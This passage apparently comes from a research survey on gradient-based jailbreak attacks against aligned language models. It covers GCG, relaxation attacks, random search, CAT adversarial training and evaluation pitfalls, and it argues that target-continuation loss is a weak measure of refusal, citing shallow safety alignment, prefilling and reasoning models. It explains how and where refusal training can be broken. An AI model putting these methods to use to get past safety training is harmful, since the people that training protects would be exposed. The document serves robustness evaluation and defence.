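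Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built the best-known attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It minimises the target-continuation loss by changing a suffix, a string of tokens that follows the request. Each round works as follows:

1. Compute the one-hot gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. Make a shortlist of promising replacements for each position.
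3. Draw a random sample of single-token substitutions from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each one to get its exact loss.
5. Keep the substitution with the lowest loss.

The formula is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line between the two embeddings. This works over short distances, but the embeddings of different tokens may be far apart. Suppose an embedding were a single number $e$, the loss were $(e-1)^2$ and the current token were at 0. The gradient there is −2. For a token at 0.5, the formula predicts a fall of 1, and the loss actually falls by 0.75. For a token at 4, the formula predicts a fall of 8 and so ranks this token first, but the loss actually rises from 1 to 9.

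*TAO-Attack* (2026) points out a related fault. The estimate combines the direction of a move with its length, so a long move can score well even if little of it is in the right direction. For example, a move of length 10 that goes 3 units downhill ranks above a move of length 1 that goes straight downhill. *TAO-Attack* therefore considers direction before length.

GCG can tolerate bad estimates because it checks the exact loss of every candidate before choosing one. But a bad estimate still wastes a run of the model, and a good substitution left off the shortlist can't be chosen in that round. According to Beyer and colleagues, GCG with its default settings uses 256,000 forward passes and 500 gradient computations per request, so almost all of the computation goes into checking candidates.

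### Relaxing the problem and projecting back

The other approach searches over continuous inputs and converts them to tokens later. In one version, each position holds a mixture of tokens, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. Mathematicians call this a relaxation because it temporarily drops the requirement that each position hold exactly one token. The weights can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works on them.

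An attack that optimizes a mixture of tokens at each position eventually has to choose one token for each. A mixture of two tokens may give a very low loss even if neither token does alone, because the model's response to an average of two embeddings may not resemble its response to either one. GBDA, an attack from 2021, uses such mixtures. PEZ, from 2023, adjusts the embeddings directly and projects them onto real tokens at every step, so it computes each gradient at an input that could actually occur.

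### Robust model or weak search?

In the 2023 experiments, when ARCA's tokens came after the user's question, ARCA did much better on the chat version of LLaMA than on Vicuna, which had been trained against harmful output. This is only limited evidence that the training worked, because the same attacks also failed most of the tests on GPT-2, where Carlini and colleagues knew a solution existed.

The researchers built each of these tests from a short text whose next word hardly varies. For example, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama" after "Barack", whatever comes before. But if the preceding text opens a bracket just before the name, the model may close the bracket instead. The researchers put up to a million token sequences in front of each text, recorded what GPT-2 produced, and chose the rarest output as the target. GBDA, the weaker of the two attacks, solved 3.1% of the tests, and 9.5%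 when it could change ten times as many tokens.

These results show that the attacks could miss solutions, but not how many they missed on Vicuna. GPT-2 has no training to refuse, and the targets were deliberately rare, occurring about once in a million sequences. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on models that are harder to attack.

Their image attacks, which always succeeded, come closer to testing whether text attacks fail because the search is weak or because the model is robust. The goal was again to make a harmful opening likely, but the search used projected gradient descent to change pixels. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, converts an image into embeddings and passes them, alongside the text, to a copy of Vicuna with unchanged parameters. So the same Vicuna that had resisted most text attacks failed every time when the search could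 use continuous inputs.

The researchers allowed unlimited changes to the image, but the attack needed only small ones. Its success proves that some embeddings make Vicuna produce harmful output, but not that text can do the same, since the embeddings computed from an image need not match those of any tokens.

Zou and colleagues supplied that evidence later in 2023. In their hardest test, an attack had to make the model produce each of 100 harmful sentences word for word. The sentence is both the target and the goal, so a failure can't be due to the judge or a poor choice of target. The four attacks changed the same number of tokens and ran for the same number of steps. The loss in the table is the cross-entropy on the target sentence.

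| Attack | Vicuna: success | Loss | Llama 2: success | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |

An evaluator using only the two relaxation methods would have recorded no failures on a model that failed on at least 88 of the 100 sentences. The difference comes entirely from the search. AutoPrompt is almost the same algorithm as GCG, but it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of candidates over all positions.

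The gap was smaller when any compliant answer counted as a success. GCG then succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna and 56% of those to Llama 2, compared with 95% and 45% for AutoPrompt. A weaker search is probably enough when many different inputs would work. PEZ and GBDA still did badly, succeeding on at most 11% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama 2.

The poor results for relaxation come from the versions available in 2023. Geisler and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent to text in 2024, and Beyer and colleagues now consider that attack competitive.

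People have also found inputs that automated searches miss. Rando and colleagues, citing work from 2024, say that manual attacks on language models still outperform automated ones, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers had long outperformed manual ones. Many successful manual attacks use role-play or persuasion over several turns, which a search that swaps single tokens is unlikely to find.

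### Gradients against random search

Since GCG computes the exact loss of every candidate, its gradients help only if they produce better candidates than random selection would. Several teams have tested this by replacing the shortlists with randomly chosen tokens and leaving everything else unchanged.

Pandya and colleagues ran both versions on 50 examples of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email. Both versions had the same starting point, number of steps and number of candidates. In single runs, the gradient version's best loss was on average 0.7 higher, which is worse, but the difference varied between examples with a standard deviation of 8.4. When the researchers averaged several runs per example, the mean difference stayed near zero and the standard deviation fell to 2.5, so chance, including the choice of starting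 point, affected the loss far more than the gradient did.

When Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on images, their runs ended at similar loss values wherever they started. A single run of GCG on text is a less reliable guide to how low the loss can go, because another run might end with a much lower loss.

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) made the comparison on refusal in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. With the same computing budget and suffix length, random local search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2, and GCG on 45%. The reported uncertainties are 4 and 5 points, so the two rates are indistinguishable. The paper also reports a much higher success rate for its full method, but the GCG figure beside it comes from other publications, and the full method tries several prompts per request.

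*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, Qwen3-4B, acting as an agent that can send messages and manage files. Attacks succeeded in about 33% of attempts with random candidates and about 25% with gradient-guided ones. The paper calls these rates comparable, and its two groups of tasks seem too few to conclude that random candidates are better.

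In random search, the attacker measures the loss of each candidate and keeps the best, which requires access to the model's probabilities but not its gradients. Random text without this search does much worse. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) found that suffixes drawn at random and used without any search were substantially less effective than those from a version of GCG that predicts its gradients to save time. In these tests, the loss guides the attack well enough, and its gradient adds little. This also fits GCG's success over AutoPrompt in 2023, since both use the same gradients and GCG gained its advantage by trying more positions.

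These findings weaken one of the usual signs of gradient masking, which is that random or black-box attacks do better than gradient-based ones. On language models this happens without any defence. Hofer and colleagues also tried TAP, a black-box attack in which one language model writes and revises the injected text. On Qwen3-4B, which had no special defence, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 23.0% for GCG. The gap between discrete tokens seems a likelier explanation than gradient masking.

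The evidence against using gradients is limited. Two of the three comparisons concern prompt injection, and the third, on refusal, used a model from 2023. Gradients might help more on other models, or when the attacker can test only a few candidates.

Researchers are still improving the search methods. *TROPT* (2026) compares 14 of them by the lowest loss each reaches. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent more than 30 existing methods and had it design, program and test new ones within a fixed computing budget. The paper describes the resulting algorithms as state-of-the-art. A model that resisted the search methods available in 2023 may therefore not resist the newer ones.

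### Training on continuous attacks

Attacks on embeddings take much less compute than attacks on tokens, which makes them useful for training. Adversarial training, the method behind the most durable image defences, needs fresh attacks throughout training, and GCG is too slow for that. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained against embedding attacks would also resist attacks made of real text.

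Their method, CAT, takes a harmful request $x$ and shifts the embedding of each token slightly, by at most 5 to 10% of the typical length of an embedding. It chooses the shifts $\delta$ to make a harmful continuation $\hat{y}$ more likely. The training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make a refusal $y$ more likely and the harmful continuation less likely for the shifted input:

$$\min_\theta \; \left[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\right]$$

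Here $f_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a continuation. The researchers limited how far training could push either term, and added ordinary conversations so that the model would remain useful. They calculate that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, needed at least 299 times as much computation.

The table gives the attack success rates of GCG and PAIR on five open models before and after training. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. The table also gives the share of 40 harmless questions that each model answered, as a check for overrefusal.

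| Model | GCG | PAIR | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 2 | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 0% | 87.5% → 0% or 10% | 100% → 97.5% |

The paper gives two different figures for PAIR on the trained Zephyr. Each attack success rate comes from only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, but the drops under GCG are too large and too consistent to be chance. A variant of the method that fine-tuned Gemma without the embedding attacks did not make it more robust, so the attacks caused the improvement.

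The protection against PAIR was much less reliable. Mistral hardly improved, and Phi-3 did not improve at all, even though it began to refuse about a third of the harmless questions. The CAPO variant reduced PAIR's success on Mistral to 7.5%, but the model answered only 64% of the harmless questions.

The drop under GCG may overstate the gain in robustness. CAT trains a model to avoid harmful continuations, and GCG optimizes the prompt to produce continuations with similar openings. Beyer and colleagues, including Xhonneux, later found that models trained with CAT assign an extremely high loss to a standard affirmative opening even when the request is harmless. GCG may therefore fail partly because the model avoids that wording. PAIR relies less on a fixed opening, which could explain why it still works on some of the models.

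Xhonneux and colleagues also suggest using embedding attacks in evaluations as a substitute for GCG that takes less compute. The losses reached by the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99 across versions of Gemma that they trained with attacks of different strengths. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation comes from four versions. All four came from one model and one training method, so the result is weak support for using embedding attacks to compare unrelated models.

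### Why embedding attacks measure a different threat

A chatbot user can send only the token sequences that the software produces from text. Beyer and colleagues call these sequences admissible. An attacker normally needs a copy of the model to send arbitrary embeddings, and could also retrain that copy to comply. Embedding attacks are therefore relevant to models that anyone can download, but they don't show what a chatbot's users could achieve. A successful embedding attack puts an upper bound only on robustness to embedding attacks, and robustness to text could be higher.

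The embeddings of real tokens are among all possible embeddings, so if no sequence of embeddings of a given length made the model comply, no text of that length would either. But a failed embedding attack doesn't establish this, because no search can rule out every sequence, and the attacks used in CAT cover only a small region around the original request. A GCG suffix adds new tokens, so it lies outside that region. There is no mathematical guarantee that training on small shifts will protect against suffixes, so the improvement under GCG is purely an experimental finding.

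### How implementation details move the result

Two evaluators can run the same attack on the same model and get quite different results. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, with 100 harmful requests. They tried several set-ups that a careful researcher might use, changing one detail at a time from the reference set-up in the first row. They counted a request as broken if any prompt tried during the attack worked.

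| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template, strict token filter | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default chat template | 85% |
| Looser token filter from a widely used GCG program | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Model weights stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, and a system prompt contains the general instructions that come before the user's message. Among the set-ups with a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. With 100 requests, a rate near 77% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The drop to 47% without a system prompt is too large for chance to explain. An evaluator who left out the system prompt would have made the model look much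 more robust than one who followed the developer's instructions.

The token filter removes candidates that no user could type. GCG works on tokens, but a user submits a string, which the tokenizer splits into tokens. If an attack places the tokens "un" and "able" side by side, the tokenizer may merge them into one token, "unable", and the model receives a different input from the one the attack tested. Beyer and colleagues found that the widely used filter misses some merges where the suffix meets the rest of the prompt, and lets through some control tokens, which users cannot normally send.

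A wrong target can matter even more. In their experiment on Llama 2, the white-space bug left an invisible token out of the target, which cut the attack success rate by 28 percentage points. The attack had to make the model skip a token that it almost always produces, which is much harder than replacing one ordinary word with another. With the correct target, the loss quickly fell to less than half the value reached with the wrong one. Such a bug causes no error message and the printed response looks normal, so Beyer and colleagues advise evaluators to compare the target with the model's responses token by token.

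## Whether a low target-continuation loss means that refusal has failed

At every step, GCG keeps the substitution with the lowest target-continuation loss, and most other token searches use the same loss. But the attacker wants the model to answer the request. A search could therefore reach a very low loss while the model still refuses, or fail to reach a low loss when a slightly different input would have made the model answer.

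### The loss and the reason for it

Let $x$ be the whole input, including any suffix, and let $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_H$ be the tokens of the target continuation. The loss that Zou and colleagues minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^*_1, \dots, y^*_H \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

Many programs divide this sum by $H$ and report the mean loss per token. For a target of fixed length, this doesn't change which input has the lowest loss.

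In the target continuation, the model agrees to the request and repeats it. For the harmless request "Tell me how to poach an egg", the target would be "Sure, here is how to poach an egg". Zou and colleagues reason that if an input puts the model in a "state" where this opening is the most likely response, the model will probably go on to give the answer. The attack then only has to control the opening.

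"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" considers a longer target and a shorter one. The longer target is a complete harmful answer, but many different answers would do, and the model may be more likely to give one that the attacker didn't write down. A complete answer also fits only one request, and the attack is meant to find suffixes that work on many. The shorter target is the first token alone, which had often been enough against models that accept images. With text, though, an input can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. Repeating the request in the target makes this less likely.

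### Four premises

Anyone who reads the loss as a measure of refusal relies on four premises:

1. The target opens a compliant answer.
2. A low loss means that the model will probably begin that way.
3. A model that begins that way goes on to comply.
4. A model that does not begin that way has refused.

An evaluator needs the first three to conclude from a low loss that refusal has failed. The fourth supports inferring robustness from a loss that stayed high.

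The rules of probability show how much work the last two premises do. Let $T$ be the event that the response begins with the target word for word, and $C$ the event that the response complies. Then

$$P(C \mid x) = P(T \mid x)\,P(C \mid T, x) + P(\text{not } T \mid x)\,P(C \mid \text{not } T, x)$$

The loss determines $P(T \mid x)$ exactly, since $P(T \mid x) = e^{-\mathcal{L}(x)}$. It doesn't determine how often the model complies after the target or how often it complies after any other opening. If the model always complied after the target and never after any other opening, the probability of compliance would equal the probability of the target, and the loss would be a perfect measure of compliance.

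For models that answer directly, the first premise is mostly safe to assume because the attacker writes the target to fit it. However, models differ in how natural a given wording is for them.

### A low loss without the opening

Suppose a target has ten tokens and an attack has found two inputs, A and B. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier tokens of the target, as in the formula for the loss.

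| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Probability of each of the other nine | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Mean loss per token | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the whole target | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Input A has the lower loss, so the attack keeps it and discards B. But with A the model starts with the target's first token only 2% of the time, compared with 60% for B. Under greedy decoding, the model produces the entire target with B, because every token of the target has a probability above one half. With A, the model produces a different first token as long as some other token has a probability above 2%, and for a harmful request the most likely alternative is usually the start of a refusal.

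The loss is calculated correctly, since the exact target is more likely with A, at 1.7% against 0.6%. But an attacker doesn't need the exact wording, and a response that starts with "Sure" and then differs from the target may be just as harmful.

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) found the same pattern as in input A on the chat model Llama 2. Liao and Sun took suffixes that had reached a low loss but still failed, and checked how the model ranked each target token among all possible next tokens. Every target token ranked at or near the top except the first, where the model preferred words such as "Sorry". The later tokens are easy to predict because the loss calculation gives the model the earlier ones. After "Sure, here is how to", a model can predict the rest by copying the request. An attack can therefore reach a low average loss while doing little to make the first token more likely, even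 though that token separates an answer from a refusal. Liao and Sun tried giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss, but this did not eliminate the failures.

A sufficiently low loss does guarantee the opening under greedy decoding. If the total loss is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the whole target has a probability above one half, so every token in it does too, and greedy decoding must produce it. That requires a mean loss below 0.07 for a target of ten tokens, or below 0.035 for 20 tokens, which is about the usual length. Above these values the guarantee weakens quickly. A mean loss of 0.41 over ten tokens guarantees only that the first token has a probability of at least 1.7%, so input A is close to the worst case.

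### Compliant openings and harmless answers

A model may not comply even when the target is likely. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from 2024. GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60%. The loss was therefore close to ideal, but the model completed the response harmlessly, in a way the researchers describe as almost mocking the attacker.

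Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected other responses of this kind in *Don't Say No*. In one, the model announces the forbidden material, then apologises and declines to provide it. In another, it agrees, then only asks whether the user needs anything else. In a third, it repeats the target sentence over and over without ever answering. A human reader would count none of these as a successful attack, although all three begin the way the attacker wanted.

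The most direct test is prefilling, which means starting the model's response with a compliant opening and letting the model continue. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, did this with Llama 2 and Gemma, using the first tokens of real harmful answers to 330 requests. As they supplied more of these tokens, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. A compliant opening therefore makes compliance far more likely, but a substantial share of responses were still harmless. An attack on the input may produce harmful responses less often than prefilling, because the search chooses the suffix only for its effect on the opening, and the suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest.

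Geisler and colleagues call the loss inconsistent, in the sense Tramèr and colleagues used for image classifiers, because a model can be likely to produce the target and then continue with a harmless answer. Even a perfect search that raised the target's probability to 100% might end at an input that the model handles safely.

Training can also make a low loss weaker evidence that refusal has failed. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made it more robust to several attacks, including those that optimise a suffix. A model trained this way has learned to refuse even after the opening that the attack makes likely.

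### Harmful answers without the target

A high target-continuation loss can also mislead, by making a successful attack look like a failed one. Geisler and colleagues followed an attack on Llama 3 8B through its first 50 steps. The attack scored the model's own responses as well as the target. At step 7, a randomly sampled response was harmful, and at step 17 the greedy response was too. The target never became very likely. Its loss fell a little at first, then rose again after the greedy response turned harmful, because the search was now optimizing for different wording.

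This is one run, but Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern over 50 requests in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*. They attacked Llama-3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 with additional training against attacks, using language models to write fluent prompts, compare their losses and revise them. The loss stayed much higher than on the original Llama 3, and the successful responses did not begin with the target. The attack success rate was still 44%, compared with 2% for GCG, which minimises the same loss. Someone who relied on GCG's success rate or on the loss would have thought that the model refused almost everything.

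Some of these responses begin with a refusal and then answer the request. Geisler and colleagues saw this on other models too. The probability of the target is close to zero for such a response, so the target loss wrongly indicates a refusal, as would a loss that penalised refusal phrases at the start. Whether refusal has failed depends on the complete response, and a judge who reads all of it would normally say that it has.

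A high loss is weak evidence of refusal for a simpler reason, which is that a compliant answer can start in many ways and the loss covers only one of them. If a model always complied and was equally likely to begin with any of 1,000 different openings, each opening would have a probability of 0.1% and therefore a loss of 6.9.

### How closely loss tracks success

The loss could fail in all these ways and still be a useful guide, if such cases were rare. When Zou and colleagues compared four attacks on exact harmful sentences, the attacks with lower losses also had higher success rates. But that test counted only the exact target as a success, so it gave the loss every advantage. Four later papers look at the link when any harmful answer counts:

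- On one request to Llama 2, Liao and Sun found that suffixes with a lower loss had a better chance of success, but some with a very low loss failed and many with a higher loss worked.
- Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 suffixes at regular intervals during a GCG run, and the suffix with the highest attack success rate was not the one with the lowest loss, either over the whole run or at its last step.
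- Sabbaghi and colleagues found that successful attempts both started and ended with lower losses than failed ones, on average, even on a model where the loss remained high throughout.
- Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, argue that averaging the loss over many requests misdirects the search, because requests that an attack has already broken still have a loss above zero and continue to absorb effort.

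These findings are compatible. The loss helps predict whether a suffix will work, but the suffix with the lowest loss often fails when others found by the same search succeed. GCG normally reports only the lowest-loss suffix. When Liao and Sun tested 30 requests on Llama 2, the attack success rate was 20% using only that suffix and 77% using every candidate the search had generated. Part of the increase comes from making many more attempts, each of which gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Occasional mistakes are unlikely to account for most of it, however, since an average of about 12,000 different suffixes worked on each request for which the attack succeeded.

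Averaging the loss over requests, which Xiao and colleagues criticise, can favour a suffix that succeeds on fewer of them. Suppose a suffix succeeds on a request whenever the loss falls below 1. One suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1 on four requests, and another has a loss of 0.8 on each. The first has the lower average, at 0.6 against 0.8, but succeeds on only three requests, while the second succeeds on all four. Unlike the margin loss for image classifiers, the target-continuation loss has no value at which success is certain and lowering it further is pointless.

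Xiao and colleagues tested a selection rule that also considers how many requests have a loss below a threshold and how high the loss is on the hardest ones. They applied it to a pool of suffixes from several short GCG runs on Llama 2. Choosing the final suffix by average loss gave an attack success rate of 55.0%, and their rule gave 78.7%. Both rules use only target-continuation losses, so the losses for individual requests contained useful information that the average left out.

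### Why the first tokens carry so much weight

Surprisingly, a loss on ten or twenty tokens works even when the response may run to several hundred. Qi and colleagues attribute this to what they call shallow safety alignment, in which training a model to refuse mostly changes the probabilities of its first few output tokens and leaves the rest of its behaviour much the same.

Their first piece of evidence is that refusals nearly always open with the same few words. Llama 2 began its responses to 96.1% of their 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable". They then tested the base versions of both models, which had been trained to predict text but not to refuse. The base Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests and the base Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers prefilled each response with "I apologize, but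 I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, people rarely apologize for declining to do something and then do it, so a model can learn this pattern without safety training. Developers can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version, token by token. They gave both models the same harmful request and the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer, and measured how much their predictions for token $k$ differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

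$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token $v$. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

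The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful response. When people write example responses for a model to imitate, they don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises responses that the model produces itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what follows one.

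Fine-tuning can undo this training quickly, which also fits the explanation. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and six updates raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed the most. An adversarial suffix can have a similar effect without changing the model's parameters. If refusal depends mainly on the opening of the response, an input that changes the opening removes most of the protection.

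These measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024. More recent evidence suggests that the opening of a response still matters a great deal. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that the latest open models remain vulnerable when an attacker writes the start of the response, although models that reason first often refuse in their final answer after producing harmful reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also says that current models differ from their base versions almost only in the first few tokens, but it relies on Qi and colleagues' 2024 work for this.

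The protection can extend beyond the opening words. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write a short assessment of the request and then a decision before it responds. The difference between this model and its unaligned version is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. Refusal still depends on a small number of positions, but a target such as "Sure, here is" no longer matches what the model writes there.

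*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also provides evidence that models retain information about harm long after the opening of a response. It interrupted responses at different points by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, then examined the model's internal state at those tokens. The further a response had gone, the more easily a simple linear classifier could tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Shallow alignment therefore describes what a model writes better than what it represents internally. A model can continue a harmful answer while its internal state clearly indicates that the answer is harmful, and developers could use that information to stop the response partway through.

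### Models that reason before answering

Many models released since 2025 write out a chain of thought before their final answer. An attacker therefore has to choose whether to put the target at the start of the reasoning or at the start of the answer, and either choice changes the original meaning of the loss.

If the target is at the start of the reasoning, a word of agreement is a poor sign of compliance. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output). The great majority of responses, including those that ended in a refusal, began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright". The premise that the target opens a compliant answer therefore fails for these models, and an attack that made "Okay" more likely would lower its loss without weakening refusal.

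The start of the output still has an unusually large effect on whether a response is harmful, even though its usual wording no longer separates compliance from refusal. Yang and colleagues forced the models to begin their reasoning with a single safety-related word. On a benchmark of harmful requests, this cut the share of harmful responses from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model, and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model. Longer safety phrases did no better overall. They also trained one artificial token to make the 8B model safer. When they placed it just before the reasoning, 2.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 41.9% when they trained such a token for the beginning of the prompt.

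Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which refusal is determined. They gave four open models 1,946 clearly harmful or borderline requests. They sampled five chains of thought for each request and five final answers for each chain of thought, and a judge scored each answer for compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied substantially less among answers to the same chain of thought than among all the answers to a request, so the prompt alone did not determine whether the model refused. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the chain of thought reduced the average standard deviation to 0.003, which means the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

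They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model finish it ten times, to see when the outcomes stopped varying. For an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they often stopped varying after the first sentence. In one case, two opening sentences that both began with "Okay, so" and meant almost the same thing led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually over the whole chain of thought. These results show that a few fixed words at the start can be compatible with either outcome. They don't measure how often one sentence is decisive, because the researchers chose requests for which the reasoning clearly made the difference.

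Other models have a weak point at the end of their reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks a signal of refusal inside reasoning models and finds that, in those with poor safety results, the signal drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Qwen3-thinking and Phi show little or no drop. Yang and colleagues, using a different measure of the signal, found a sharp fall at the first token of the reasoning. The two findings are compatible, but together they make it hard to name one position where every reasoning model's refusal can fail.

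Moving the target to the start of the final answer avoids the problem with "Okay" but creates another. The answer depends on the chain of thought $r$ that comes before it, so the probability that the answer begins with the target is

$$P(T \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,P(T \mid x, r)$$

The sum covers every chain of thought the model might write, which is far too many to compute. An attacker can estimate it from a few samples, but the estimate is noisy, and each new candidate input needs new samples. Using one fixed chain of thought, or none, makes the loss easy to compute again, but it then measures how the model would respond after reasoning it might never produce for that input. For GPT-OSS-20B, where the chain of thought nearly determines the result, a loss calculated this way could be very low even if the model always refuses in normal use.

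The claim that refusal depends on the first few tokens therefore holds best for models that answer immediately. In reasoning models, refusal often depends heavily on a few points in the output, but these points vary from one model to another. Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, several of them distilled without safety training of their own, so larger models may behave differently.

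### The case for the loss

One good reason attackers still use the target-continuation loss despite these faults is that it takes less computation. The target's tokens are known in advance, so a model can calculate all their probabilities in a single pass. To score an actual response, the model must first generate it one token at a time, and a judge must then read it. Geisler and colleagues report that a version of GCG that scores whole responses took 9.4 times as long per step, on average. A search that examines hundreds of candidates at every step can therefore test many more in the same time with the target-continuation loss.

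The loss also provides a signal before any input has succeeded. The judge that Geisler and colleagues used nearly always gave a score close to 0 or close to 1. When a model refuses every request, these scores are all about the same, so the search can't use them to determine which of two failed inputs is closer to success. The target-continuation loss differs between the two inputs even if both lead to a flat refusal. The attack by Geisler and colleagues uses this signal too. It scores the model's own responses but also keeps the fixed target as one of its samples, because early in an attack on a well-defended model there may be no harmful response to learn from.

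Finally, the loss has a gradient with respect to the input, which a judge's yes-or-no verdict lacks. It is unclear how much this gradient helps. Earlier comparisons on Llama 2 and on prompt injection showed no clear advantage for gradients over random substitutions. On Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues found that random substitutions were consistently worse, and concluded that the gradient is "somewhat informative". They also found that the gradient of the ordinary target loss was good enough for proposing substitutions, as long as they used a score based on whole responses to choose among them. They suspect that the proposals needn't be very accurate because GCG tries so many candidates per step.

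That result matches what Liao and Sun found when they tried all the suffixes that GCG had generated. The target-continuation loss is better for guiding a search towards promising inputs than for identifying which of them work. An evaluator can still use the loss for the search, since it takes little compute, and have a judge read the responses to many of the candidates, as Beyer and colleagues did in their tests of GCG. This finds successes that testing only the lowest-loss candidate would miss, but it can't find harmful answers in parts of the input space that the loss-guided search never explored.

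## Comparing models and defences with one fixed target

A single attack uses the target-continuation loss only to compare inputs to the same model. Evaluators also use it to compare models, by how low GCG can push the loss on each or how often GCG then succeeds. Beyer and colleagues point out that nearly all the targets in public datasets follow one "Sure, here is" pattern. A comparison based on these targets assumes that this opening is equally easy to elicit from every model.

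### The standard opening on a harmless request

Beyer and colleagues checked that assumption with a harmless request for a blog post about training a language model with a popular software library. The target followed the usual pattern of agreeing to write the post. They measured its loss on a range of models, both over the whole phrase and for the word "Sure" alone. Similar losses would have meant that the target suited all the models about equally, but the losses differed widely. Several models with extra safety training gave the opening an extremely high loss, including models trained with CAT (which uses embedding attacks), circuit breakers and latent adversarial training.

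One request and one phrase are enough to show that the assumption fails, but not to estimate how far off each model's loss is. Other papers also find that models differ in how they start their responses. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, observed that Llama 3 rarely starts with "Sure" and often starts with "Here". When they removed "Sure" from the targets and reran GCG on Llama 3, the attack reached lower losses and succeeded more often. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) found that "Sure" and "Here" were the dominant opening words in its attacks on Llama 2, while Llama 3.1 tended towards "To" and "I". "I" is an awkward target because many refusals also begin with it.

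### Three explanations of a high loss

If the standard target has a much higher loss on one model than on another, the first model may refuse more reliably. It may also just word its answers differently, or its developers may have trained it against the target's wording.

A little probability separates refusal from wording. Let $T$ again be the event that the response begins with the target, and $C$ the event that it complies. Assume for now that a response with the target opening always complies. Then $P(T \mid x) = P(C \mid x)\,P(T \mid C, x)$, and the loss splits into two parts:

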